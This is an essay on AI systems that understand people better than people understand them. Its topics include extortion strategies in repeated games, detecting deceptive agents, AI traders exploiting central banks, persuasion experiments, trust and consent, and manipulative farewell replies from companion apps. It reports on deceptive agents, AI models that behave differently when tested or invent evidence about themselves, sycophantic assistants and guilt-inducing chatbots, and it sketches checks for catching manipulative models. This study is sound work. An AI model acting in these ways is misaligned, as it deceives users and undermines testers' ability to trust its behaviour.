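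### Extortion without a user model

A player can also profit from knowing how an opponent adapts, without predicting any particular move. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* for one of the most studied games in economics and biology. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly, and in each round they choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

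Press and Dyson found strategies that let one player, X, impose a fixed relationship between the two average scores, whatever the other player, Y, does. The extortionate ones impose

s(X) − 1 = χ × (s(Y) − 1)

where s is a player's average score, 1 is the score from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, X gets three times as much as Y of everything above that one point.

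X needs to remember only the previous round. In one strategy with a factor of 3, X cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after X alone cooperated, 7/26 after Y alone cooperated, and never after both defected. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. Y gets 3 points in each of those rounds and nothing in the other four, for an average of about 1.91, while X averages about 3.73. This is unfair, but Y cannot score more by cooperating less. A player who keeps adjusting his behaviour to raise his own score will therefore tend towards full cooperation, which also gives X the highest possible score. In simulations with a factor of 5, Press and Dyson found that Y reached full cooperation every time, though they did not prove that he always would.

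X never needs a model of Y as an individual. Press and Dyson write that X can stop paying attention once its strategy is in place. They also prove that a longer memory gives no advantage against an opponent who remembers only the last round, so Y can't escape by remembering more of the game. The retailer's advantage in the haggle, by contrast, depends on what it knows about the particular customer.

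If Y realises that X might respond to resistance, he can treat the arrangement as an ultimatum and refuse it. If he defects in every round, both players get 1 point a round. Y loses about 0.91 points a round by refusing, but X loses about 2.73, so X has a good reason to offer better terms. If X has stopped watching, however, Y loses those points without getting better terms. A customer who walks away from an automated assistant may have no way of finding out whether anyone is watching.

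Two players who both know these strategies can do better. Each can fix the other's score, so they can agree to give each other 3 points a round, as Press explains in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012). A player who secretly breaks the agreement cannot raise his own score, because the other player controls it.

Real people often refuse to cooperate with an extortionate opponent. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with either extortionate or generous opponents. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalysed the data, the players were first-year biology students who played 60 rounds against a computer program. Nobody told the students what they were playing against. The extortionate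 programs outscored every student they met but earned less than the generous ones, because students withheld cooperation even though this cost them money.

Refusing extortion does not always work. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found, as their title states, that *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortion was profitable only with a €10 bonus, but extortioners who had that incentive did not become more cooperative when their partners resisted. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a stable equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

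Power can also let one side gain at the other's expense. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* included a treatment in which one player could have a partner replaced. The stronger players who extorted earned an average of 27.1 cents, while their partners earned 16.1. When the stronger player didn't extort, both earned an average of 22.1 cents. The extorters didn't need to predict their partners especially well, because the partners had more to lose by refusing.

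Extortion also works badly between extortioners. If both players demand three times the other's gain, the only scores that satisfy both demands are 1 point each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that such strategies tend to evolve into less coercive ones, unless the players using them have an informational advantage that lets them recognise each other and exploit only everyone else.

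### Noticing that something is wrong

Y could refuse because he knew the terms. A person facing someone who reasons more deeply may not know what the other side is doing, but she may still notice that the results do not fit her expectations. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence based on this idea with simulated agents that reason to different depths, like the players in the earlier number-guessing game.

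In one game, a sender divides a unit of money with a receiver in each of 12 rounds. If the receiver refuses an offer, neither gets anything for that round. The receiver knows about senders who make offers at random and senders who start low and raise their offers when refused. It therefore refuses low offers from a sender who seems to be bargaining, but accepts anything from one who seems random, because refusing a random sender cannot improve the next offer.

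A deeper sender can simulate this reasoning and exploit it. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a bargaining sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting because a random sender is as likely to produce a string of low offers as any other sequence. The sender's second-order model lets it deceive the receiver, as the shop's assistant would with its invented "last discount".

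Alon and colleagues gave the receiver two checks that do not require it to understand the trick. The first compares the pattern of offers with what each familiar type of sender would produce. For example, a file-compression program can shrink a repetitive list of offers more than a varied one, so a list that shrinks too much probably did not come from a random sender. The second check compares the receiver's total earnings with what it would expect to earn from each type. If the sender's behaviour fits none of the familiar types, the receiver refuses every remaining offer, even though this costs it money.

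The threat changes what the sender does from the start. The sender still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and give away more to avoid setting off the checks. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

This defence assumes that the receiver knows how ordinary senders behave, and that the sender knows about the checks and believes the receiver will carry out its threat. The receiver treats any misfit as a sign of an opponent outside its model, but its picture of ordinary senders could be wrong. With strict settings, the receiver mistook genuinely random senders for deceivers and turned down money it should have accepted. Some settings cut its earnings by more than half compared with having no checks. A sender that knows how the checks work can also stay just within their limits. Alon and colleagues suggest using similar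 checks to catch language models that manipulate people, but their experiments involved no people or language models.

The washing-machine customer would struggle to apply the second check because she does not know what price to expect. If she could compare receipts with a hundred other customers, she might notice that people who mention a flood pay $30 more. She could then refuse to deal with the assistant without knowing how it spots desperate customers. But her refusal would be a useful threat only if the retailer realized why it was losing sales.

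### A central bank that traders can predict

Brunnermeier's main example of a harmful asymmetry is the relationship between central banks and financial markets. Much of that relationship resembles the meeting-place game, because a central bank benefits from being predictable. The bank typically sets a short-term interest rate, while traders' decisions shape the longer-term rates that affect mortgages and business loans. If the bank makes clear how it will respond to inflation, for example, traders can anticipate its decisions, and long-term rates may move in the direction it wants before it acts.

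The two sides' interests can diverge when the bank might have to use its own balance sheet, for example by lending to firms in trouble or buying bonds to stop interest rates from rising. If traders know what will prompt a rescue, they can act to make one likely. Suppose many of them borrow heavily to buy the same bonds. A rise in interest rates could then cause a crash, so the bank might have to keep rates low or bail the traders out. Brunnermeier describes this as a trap, in which traders change the bank's best response by making the financial system more fragile. He adds that the problem gets worse when the bank is predictable, because risk then appears low and traders borrow more, which makes the system even more fragile.

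Traders can attack a central bank's commitments without AI, and Brunnermeier cites George Soros as the model. He worries that AI would make such attacks harder to see coming. AI traders could learn how a central bank responds from its speeches, minutes and past decisions, but the bank could not read their strategies. It might recognise a trap only after walking into it, just as the Go commentators understood move 37 only later in the game. Brunnermeier thinks the bank would then have to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This is sensible if traders are trying to exploit the bank, but otherwise it can mean passing up a policy that would have worked better.

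One of Brunnermeier's remedies is to replace finely tuned rules with strict, blunt ones. For example, a regulator might limit every firm to the same level of borrowing instead of using a formula that adjusts for hundreds of kinds of risk. A simple limit gives an AI trader fewer details to exploit, and the regulator can enforce it without understanding the trader's strategy. But a blunt rule treats good and bad risks alike, so a careful pension fund would face the same limit as a reckless hedge fund. Brunnermeier acknowledges this drawback and calls the change a retreat.

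His other remedy is to randomize, like a player who flips the coin in matching pennies. Central banks have often been deliberately vague about whom they would rescue, hoping that nobody would rely on a rescue. Brunnermeier expects AI systems to work out any rule behind the vagueness. The only reliable form of ambiguity would then be genuine randomness within limits that the bank announces.

An invented example shows how this might work. Suppose a group of traders would gain $10 billion from a trap if the bank rescued them and lose $5 billion if it didn't. If the chance of a rescue is r, the trap pays on average when

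10r − 5(1 − r) > 0

which means when r is greater than one third. If the bank drew lots and rescued firms only one time in four, the traders would lose $1.25 billion on average and would do better not to set the trap.

But the bank would also have to refuse three rescues in four, including some for firms that had set no trap and whose failure would hurt thousands of people. A player loses nothing by tossing a coin in matching pennies because heads and tails are equally good choices, but rescuing a firm is usually better or worse than letting it fail. Randomness in ordinary interest-rate decisions would also do harm, because honest borrowers would find it harder to plan and lenders would probably charge more for the extra uncertainty.

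The bank would also have to obey the draw. Brunnermeier argues that central banks cannot credibly promise to refuse bailouts, because they have to decide quickly and can't easily tell a firm that is short of cash from one that is insolvent. If traders expect the bank to ignore an unlucky draw when the system is about to break, they will set the trap anyway. Randomisation therefore looks weakest for large rescues, where Brunnermeier most needs it, and more practical for smaller choices between about equally good options, such as which day to buy bonds.

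Brunnermeier calls his policy suggestions speculative. He assumes that traders would keep their advantage even if central banks also used AI, which is far from certain. Rajan concluded that policy changes would need more experience and debate. That seems right for remedies with significant drawbacks. A central bank that gave up predictability too early would be guarding against an opponent that may never appear, and it would lose the benefits illustrated by the meeting-place game.

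### Does reading people bring influence over them?

The traders in Brunnermeier's scenario profit by anticipating the central bank, without persuading it of anything. Many people worry about a different danger, that AI systems that understand people well will be able to talk them into things. To test this, researchers have to separate the effect of knowing about a person from the effects of having plenty of facts and writing fluently. The cleanest comparison tests the same model with and without information about the person.

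*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans debated online with either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, its advantage over people was not statistically significant. Human opponents did not become significantly more persuasive when they received the same facts.

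This is weaker evidence that personalisation works than it seems. The headline result compares a personalised GPT-4 with people, so it also reflects everything else that GPT-4 does differently. Even if only the personalised version has a statistically significant advantage over people, the difference between it and the non-personalised version may be small or due to chance.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also from 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues report a much larger set of experiments. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to increased its effect on opinions only slightly, by less than one percentage point on average. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked better, making it about 27 per cent more persuasive than a basic instruction to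 persuade did. Training models further to persuade made them as much as 51 per cent more persuasive. Instructions to appeal to the person's own moral values, or to draw out their experiences before making a case, worked less well than the basic instruction.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A system that knows almost nothing about a person could therefore persuade her with a long list of claims, some of them false.

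The effect of fluency is harder to isolate, because the larger models, which were somewhat more persuasive, generally know more as well as write better. Comparing what the same model writes with and without personal information avoids this problem. This comparison suggests that personalisation has a minor influence on political opinions, at least with the information these models received.

AI systems can still be very persuasive overall. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence of influence, and the donations suggest that the effect goes beyond survey answers. But it does not show that the AI systems understood their audience better than the experts did, since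 they might have had more facts available or produced arguments faster.

The 2025 experiments may also understate the effect of reading people. A model without a profile could still adapt to what someone wrote during the conversation, so the comparison measured only the value of extra information supplied in advance. Conversations with AI were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a short written message, and adapting to the person may account for some of that difference, though a conversation also has room for more arguments. A model might also learn more from ten years of purchases and searches than from basic facts and stated opinions. A company with such records might find the few people whom a particular message would sway, but the effect on them would barely change the average across everyone.

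In the washing-machine haggle, though, the retailer does not need to persuade the customer of anything. If the retailer knows she will pay $600, its assistant can quote that price and wait.

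## Trusting a system one cannot read

After settling the price, the washing-machine customer asks the assistant whether a $90 extended warranty is worth buying. She has to decide whether to believe the answer without seeing how the assistant reached it, and the assistant may be able to predict what would convince her. Philosophers who write about trust mostly have people in mind, but their distinctions also help with her problem.

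### Trust and reliance

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of goodwill. Relying on someone requires only that they behave as expected. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours told the time by them. If he had slept in, he might have disappointed them but would not have let them down, because they weren't counting on his goodwill.

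Trust also involves giving someone discretion. In her 1991 lectures, *Trust*, Baier described trusting others as letting them decide how best to advance one's welfare and being willing to wait for an account of what they did. She distinguished trustworthiness from the mechanical dependability of a well-programmed robot. A washing machine needs only to be dependable, but an AI agent that chooses one for someone has discretion. People now give AI systems discretion they would normally give only to someone they trusted, without knowing whether anything in those systems corresponds to goodwill.

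Hardin (2002) argues in *Trust and Trustworthiness* that trust often depends on "encapsulated interest". I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you a reason to take my interests seriously. On this account, the customer should consider the incentives of the retailer, which wants her to come back whatever the assistant is like. But that incentive protects her only from treatment she would notice. If she never finds out that the warranty is poor value, she may still come back to buy a dryer.

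The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people need to place trust intelligently, which means trusting those who are trustworthy and not those who aren't. She thinks trust should follow evidence that someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand.

### Surgeons, guide dogs and confidence tricksters

If trust should follow evidence, there is a simple argument against trusting AI systems:

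1. Trust is warranted only when there is evidence of the other party's motives and competence.
2. People get this evidence by reading the other party.
3. People cannot read AI systems, while AI systems can learn which signs win trust.
4. Trust in AI systems is therefore unwarranted.

A patient who needs her appendix removed has good evidence of her surgeon's competence from the surgeon's licence, the hospital's reputation and the results of earlier operations. Hardly any of her evidence comes from reading the surgeon, since they may have talked for only ten minutes and she will be unconscious during the operation. *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* (1992) similarly treats close relationships as only one source of the knowledge that supports trust.

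Even requiring evidence may be too strict. Baier thought that reasonable trust needs good grounds for confidence in someone's goodwill, "or at least the absence of good grounds" for expecting ill will or indifference. That is why it can be reasonable to ask a stranger for directions. This weaker standard does less to justify the customer's trust, because the retailer profits from selling warranties and she has some reason to expect indifference.

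Trust can be warranted even when one can't read the other party's reasons. A blind person crossing a road with a guide dog can't ask the dog why it has stopped. But she has strong evidence of its competence, because trainers have tested it and she has walked with it for months. She also has no reason to think it behaved well in training to mislead her later. Baier went further in a later article, quoted in ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust*, writing that only those with limited knowledge of others, and usually even less control over them, can trust them.

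The confidence trickster is the opposite case. His victim can read him carefully and find warmth, candour and expertise, because he has learned how honest advisers behave. A sign is evidence of honesty only if honest people show it more often than dishonest people do:

odds of honesty after the sign = odds before × (share of honest people who show it / share of dishonest people who show it)

Suppose half of all financial advisers are honest, and 90 per cent of the honest ones mention a drawback of what they are selling, compared with 30 per cent of the dishonest ones. Hearing an adviser mention a drawback raises the chance that the adviser is honest from 50 to 75 per cent. Once the dishonest advisers learn to mention drawbacks just as often, hearing one leaves the chance at 50 per cent.

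An AI system can acquire such signs without anyone intending to deceive. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that assistants trained this way tend to give agreeable answers over accurate ones, partly because those judgements are biased. If people prefer answers that sound frank, training can produce a frank tone whether or not the content is frank.

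People can have good evidence for trusting a surgeon or a guide dog without being able to read either one, so the argument doesn't rule out all trust in AI systems. It does show that people shouldn't trust a system because of the impression it makes. If the assistant admits that the warranty "isn't right for everyone", the customer should treat this as weak evidence that its advice is honest.

Baier also proposed a moral test for trust, that it should be able to survive each side knowing what the other relies on. If a surgeon learns that her patient is relying on her professional pride, she will probably take more care. But if the customer learned that the retailer was relying on her not to compare warranty prices, she would stop trusting its advice. Baier warned that inspecting healthy trust can damage it, and suggested using the test only where some distrust already exists, as it does with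 a seller's advice about its own warranty.

### Relying on what others understand

The strongest reply to the argument is that institutions can supply the evidence that individuals can't gather. Under Definition 3 in Brunnermeier's account of asymmetric understanding, a group understands something, relative to a question, if its members' partial pictures jointly pass the test in Definition 1 when combined through institutions that each member can justifiably trust. Such trust is justified when each part has at least one member who understands it and the institutions allow people to evaluate performance, detect important deviations and impose consequences. In a hospital, for example, the surgeon needn't understand in detail how the anaesthetic works, and the patient needn't understand surgery or anaesthesia.

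Brunnermeier uses aspirin to show that people can understand something well enough to use it without knowing how it works. The drug went on sale in 1899, and doctors learned its effects from clinical observation and statistics. John Vane explained the mechanism only in 1971. By Brunnermeier's account, his explanation did not change how doctors prescribed aspirin, so society had already understood the drug well enough for that purpose.

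But an AI agent, unlike aspirin, might adapt to its testers by working out what a test measures, behaving differently during the test or inventing evidence about itself. Brunnermeier worries that AI could also weaken the institutions themselves, for example by making false evidence harder to detect.

This limit is serious but does not rule out institutional trust in AI. Surgeons adapt to their testers too. A surgeon who knows that the hospital will publish her patients' death rate may avoid risky patients, so institutions check which patients she turns away. In some fields, they can check a result without understanding its source. Brunnermeier, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, counts computer-verified proofs that nobody has fully absorbed as correct but outside collective understanding. A mathematician can still rely on such a proof, however strange the system that produced it, if the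 checking program is sound and the formal statement is the one she cares about. No similar program can check whether a warranty is good value for a particular customer.

*Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) objects that human experts answer to peer review, ethical codes and professional accountability, while generative AI has no equivalent. Experts in some professions also have a fiduciary duty to the people who depend on them. These differences are a good reason not to treat a chatbot like a doctor, but the companies that build and deploy it can still be accountable. As Brunnermeier notes, a system's opacity doesn't remove their responsibility for it.

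The reply also seems to move the problem to the bodies that license surgeons, which most patients know little about. Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge*, discusses a similar problem in response to Hardin's work on government. He accepts that trust in government may be overrated, but thinks that calling it impossible or unnecessary is an overstatement. A patient doesn't need to audit the licensing body herself if journalists, courts and rival hospitals would probably expose serious failures. For a new AI product, she would first have to find out whether anyone could expose them.

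### Safeguards that do not require reading anyone

Rajan listed the safeguards that finance already uses with opaque people and firms, by the problem they address:

- When nobody can explain a party's decisions, others can require capital, collateral and margins, which are deposits against possible losses.
- When its aims may conflict with theirs, they can supervise it and make it bear some of the losses.
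- When it may become dominant, they can limit its size and borrowing, keep the market diverse and encourage competition.

Many of these would work for AI agents. A user can set a spending limit or ask a rival company's system for a second opinion. Making the agent bear losses is harder. A human trader who breaks the rules risks dismissal or prosecution, but Brunnermeier points out that an AI system has no career to protect. The losses would have to fall on the company that built or deployed it, which would then have a reason to control the agent.

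These safeguards mostly support reliance rather than trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. For many purposes, reliance is enough. If the customer can cancel the warranty within a month for a full refund, she can buy it now and check the terms later, without judging the assistant's motives.

### When to defer to an AI system

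A refund does little to help someone decide whether to accept a diagnosis. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines whether a reliable AI system's judgement should replace a person's own reasons or count as one more reason alongside them.

The argument for replacement rests on track records. Suppose an AI system reads a certain kind of scan correctly 90 per cent of the time and a doctor 70 per cent. If there are two equally likely diagnoses and their errors are independent, then when they disagree, the system is right with probability

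(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

A doctor who prefers her own judgement in these cases will usually be wrong. But suppose she knows that the patient has a scar from an old operation, which the system has no record of, and that she is right about such patients 95 per cent of the time. Even if the system's accuracy stays at 90 per cent, it is right in only about 32 per cent of their disagreements. Always replacing her judgement with the system's would waste what she knows.

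Lange prefers to treat the system's output as one reason among others. He also worries that people will assume a successful system has already considered everything they know, and that it won't show hesitation or self-doubt when it is wrong. His rule is to defer to a system of established reliability except when:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
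- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice, this rule is closer to replacing one's own judgment with the system's, with some exceptions, than to weighing all the evidence, but that makes it easier to follow. Its weak point is the last exception, because people can easily persuade themselves that their case is special. A hospital could guard against this by recording how often doctors were right when they overruled the system.

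Under the rule, the customer has no reason to defer to the assistant about the warranty. She has no evidence that anyone has tested the quality of its advice, and an assistant that accurately predicts what she will pay may still be bad at judging what she should buy.

### When the user disagrees

People who doubt an AI system's answer often tell it so and see how it responds. To test what people can learn from this, Alnasser and colleagues asked 14 language models questions that called for facts, explanations or advice, then challenged the answers with prepared wording that ranged from mild doubt to "That's completely false". They had one of the 14, Llama 3.3 70B, classify all 32,340 replies, including its own.

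The models validated the user in 85 per cent of replies, for example by apologising or praising the objection, but kept their original claim in 65 per cent. An apology was a weak sign that a model had changed its position, since models kept their claim in 59 per cent of replies with an apology and 68 per cent of those without. Models apologised in 23 per cent of replies to mild challenges and 42 per cent of replies to strong ones. A person who apologises for an answer has usually reconsidered it, so users may wrongly assume that the model has too.

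Keeping the claim was usually right for factual questions, because about 96 per cent of the first answers were correct. The challenges contained no new facts, so a model that abandoned its claim was responding to pressure, and the change was no evidence that the first answer had been wrong. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies, compared with 40 per cent for DeepSeek 7B, a small and much older model.

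The models' first answers were so rarely wrong that the study can't show how well models respond when a user correctly points out a factual mistake. A model that kept its first answer whatever the user said would do well on these questions but badly on questions it first got wrong. Researchers would need both kinds of question to know whether a model responds to reasons. The classification is also imprecise. Llama 3.3 70B and a human annotator agreed on what had happened to the claim in only 71 per cent of a sample, though two human annotators did no better. Much of the disagreement was about how far a model had revised its claim.

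When users challenged their advice, models referred them to an outside expert or source in 57 per cent of replies about health and 49 per cent of replies about legal matters. This is useful if the person can see a doctor or lawyer, because it directs them to someone who is accountable. If a fact is in dispute, the user would do better to check an independent source than to keep objecting until the model changes its answer.

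### Track records and updates

A long record of good results is strong evidence about an AI system, provided that the system stays the same. Suppose it handles n cases without a serious error. The highest error rate f that would still give it a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record satisfies

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 cases with no known errors, an error rate much above 0.3 per cent is unlikely. This calculation assumes that errors occur independently, that future cases resemble past ones and that someone would have noticed any error. The last assumption often fails for advice. A retailer may have thousands of satisfied warranty customers who never needed a repair and so never found out what the warranty excluded.

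An update weakens the evidence, because the 1,000 cases come from the old version. The company's record of safe updates provides some evidence about the new version, but that record is much shorter. If none of its last 20 updates introduced a serious fault, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 14 per cent for the chance that the next one will. A system with millions of successful conversations may therefore have only a short record of safe updates. Alnasser and colleagues tested fixed versions of models that companies update frequently, so their findings have the same limitation.

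A developer can run the new version on old cases before releasing it. If it still handles them well, that is good evidence that the update has not broken what used to work. The evidence is weaker if the developer also trained the new version on those cases, or if the model can recognise that it is being tested. The test also provides little evidence about new kinds of cases. And the retailer could change the warranty advice without any update, by telling the assistant to sell more warranties this month.

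Even an unchanged system may have a record that covers only small decisions. A confidence trickster may repay several small loans on time before asking for a large one. An AI agent can present the same problem without planning to, because its users may have started by giving it small purchases. A hundred good grocery orders are little evidence of how well it would choose a house or invest a pension. Until it has a record with large sums, a spending limit protects its user better than its past success does.

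## Consent when the AI system understands the user far better

Suppose the washing-machine customer clicks "I agree" to buy the $90 warranty. The retailer may now charge her card, which would have been theft before she agreed. Consent changes what others may do to a person only under certain conditions, and an AI system that understands the customer much better than she understands it could undermine several of those conditions.

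### What makes consent valid

Most thinking about these conditions comes from medicine. The bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp, in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, list the elements that most writers accept:

- competence, the ability to make the decision in question;
- disclosure of what the other party proposes and what could go wrong;
- understanding of what that party has disclosed;
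- voluntariness;
- the consent itself.

Competence depends on the task and the time. Someone may be able to decide about a simple procedure but not a complicated one, or may be unable to decide during an acute illness but able a month later.

Faden and Beauchamp think this list works better as a guide for hospital rules than as a definition. For example, a doctor who needs an operation may already know everything her surgeon would disclose. They define informed consent as intentionally authorising something with substantial understanding and while substantially free of control by others. Requiring substantial understanding is realistic, since nobody understands everything about an operation. Authorising something means more than going along with it. A child who submits to a punishment at school has not given permission for it. They reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research,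 but accept that the idea could extend to everyday dealings such as appliance repairs.

They contrast this with consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. Under a North Carolina statute they describe, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient had not. The customer's click is consent in the institutional sense, but it does not establish whether she authorised the sale in the fuller sense.

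### Three things a user might agree to

A single "I agree" button can cover three separate agreements. The customer might agree to let the retailer *model* her by drawing conclusions from what she writes and buys. She might agree to let it use that model to *influence* her, for example by choosing when to mention the warranty. She might also agree to a particular *act* that the assistant proposes, such as charging her $90.

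People can give any one of these kinds of consent without the others. A patient who tells a clinic that she is afraid of needles has agreed to let it know this, but not to let it use her fear to sell her sedation. Someone trying to quit smoking might gladly give all three kinds to an app that learns when her cravings come, distracts her at those moments and offers to cancel her cigarette order.

Being modelled is the hardest thing to give informed consent to. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue that people cannot foresee what others will infer from the data they disclose. They give the example of the American retailer Target, which predicted which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls. A father complained about the baby adverts his teenage daughter was receiving and later found out that she was pregnant. She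 had disclosed her purchases, but she could not have known from a bottle of vitamins what it would reveal when combined with the rest of her shopping.

Pistilli and Trevelin also argue that people cannot meaningfully withdraw consent once a developer has trained a model on their data, because removing the data's influence may require retraining the model. This problem is serious for training data but less so for a user model, which a company can delete or decline to store.

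### The argument that consent fails

The case against relying on a user's consent goes as follows:

1. Consent is valid only if a person substantially understands what she is agreeing to and is substantially free of control by others.
2. Users cannot foresee what an AI system will infer about them.
3. A system that models a user well can choose the moment and the wording most likely to win a yes.
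4. Consent that such a system obtains is therefore invalid, or carries little weight.

The first premise is close to Faden and Beauchamp's definition, and few people would reject it outright. But the understanding has to be about what the person is authorising. A customer buying a warranty needs to know what it covers, how long it lasts and what it costs. She doesn't need to know how the assistant chose its words, just as she doesn't need to know how the retailer trained its sales staff.

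This limits what the second premise can show. Unforeseeable inferences undermine her agreement to being modelled, and therefore her agreement to being influenced, but they don't by themselves prevent her from understanding the warranty. Even her agreement to being modelled can still be valid if it is broad and she knows that it is. Faden and Beauchamp allow a patient to authorise a doctor to make all decisions about treatment. Similarly, a person could tell an assistant to infer whatever it likes about her health and use those inferences only to plan her meals. She can't foresee each inference, but she can understand the purpose and the limit, neither of which she could learn from a notice that promises to "personalise your experience".

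The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which claims both that the system can find the right moment and wording and that using them amounts to control. The persuasion experiments described earlier found that personal information made models only slightly more persuasive about politics, so it isn't safe to assume that a system can talk anyone into anything.

Timing may matter more, because a person's willingness changes from day to day. Suppose someone would accept an offer on one evening in 20. An app that asks once, on a random evening, has a 5 per cent chance of a yes. If it asks every evening for 30 days, and the evenings are independent, the chance of at least one yes is

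1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

The app that keeps asking needs no model of her. If an app could recognise the one evening in 20 when she would agree, it would need to ask only once, and she would have much less reason to notice that anyone was trying to persuade her.

People often time requests without invalidating the answer. A teenager asks for the car when his mother is in a good mood, and an ice-cream seller turns up on hot days. Heat makes ice cream more enjoyable without making the buyer worse at judging whether she wants one. Timing is worrying when the person's judgement is worse than usual, or when they will agree just to end the conversation. Because competence can vary with time, a system that chooses when to ask can, in effect, choose how competent the person is at that moment.

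### The surgeon who needs a signature

Patients consent to operations they could not explain, performed by surgeons who know far more about the patients' bodies than the patients do. If superior understanding invalidated consent, hardly any surgery would be permissible. This is a decisive objection to the argument in its broadest form.

The usual reply is that a surgeon's superior knowledge is about the operation, while the AI system's is about the person deciding. A surgeon does not study which patients give in when they are tired and then ask them to sign the consent form late at night. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) points out that people who undergo surgery or hire a lawyer are also often protected by a fiduciary duty, which does not currently extend to conversational AI.

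The reply idealises surgeons a little. They can steer patients by quoting the survival rate and leaving out the death rate, and some have a financial stake in the decision. But a good surgeon also uses knowledge of the patient to improve her consent, by drawing a diagram if she struggles with long explanations or waiting until she has calmed down if she is frightened. An AI assistant could do the same for a customer who finds percentages confusing by telling her that about three machines in 100 break down in the second year.

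Tailoring a request does not by itself make consent valid or invalid. A company can test the effect of tailoring by showing some people the tailored request and others a plain one, then asking both groups about the terms. If the people who saw the tailored version understand the terms better, it has helped them decide. If they agree more often but understand the terms no better, the company has reason to suspect that the wording is bypassing their judgement.

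A narrower version of the argument still holds. Consent is in doubt when a system uses what it knows about a person to shape its request in ways that make her more likely to agree without helping her understand it better. The doubt is greater when the system's operator benefits from her agreement and she doesn't know what the system is doing.

### A poker game with a champion

An amateur agrees to play poker against a world champion for $200. She cannot read the champion, who reads her easily and will use this to bluff her and to time each bet for when she is most likely to make a mistake. She will probably lose, but her consent is still valid.

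She knows the rules, including the rule that players may deceive each other about their cards. She knows that her opponent is better, she has capped her losses, and she can leave. She has consented to the risk of losing money to someone who understands her better, because she agreed to these terms before the champion had a chance to influence her.

Small changes would undo this, even if the cards and the bluffs stayed the same. If the champion posed as a beginner, the other player would not understand what she was agreeing to. If the champion learned that she had just lost her job and phoned that evening to suggest higher stakes, the champion's skill at reading people would have shaped both the game and her decision to play.

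The customer haggling over the washing machine is in a worse position than the amateur poker player, because she thinks the assistant is a script with a fixed discount and doesn't know that it estimates what each customer will pay. A notice telling her this would help, but she would still be worse off, because she needs a washing machine and the amateur doesn't need to play poker.

### A companion app that notices loneliness

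Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. Suppose one such app infers from the timing and length of a user's messages that she is loneliest on Sunday nights. At 1 a.m. on a Monday, it offers her a one-year subscription for $70, and she accepts.

Loneliness can make a companion app more valuable to a user. She may really want company at one in the morning, and the app provides some. But if the app detects her loneliness and uses that moment to sell her an annual subscription, she commits to a year while in a mood that may last only a night. That is a good reason to give her consent less weight. A one-month subscription with easy cancellation would fit the need the app detected.

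Companion apps already act on users at a sensitive moment, when the user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these apps respond. They first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations across three sets of records, more often in longer conversations.

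They then tested six popular apps, with GPT-4o writing the user's side of each chat. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell and recorded the reply, 200 times per app. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the goodbye. The share was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave no such replies. The study's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the other five. Two of the researchers did the coding, and some of the replies they counted were mild, such as asking whether the user was leaving already.

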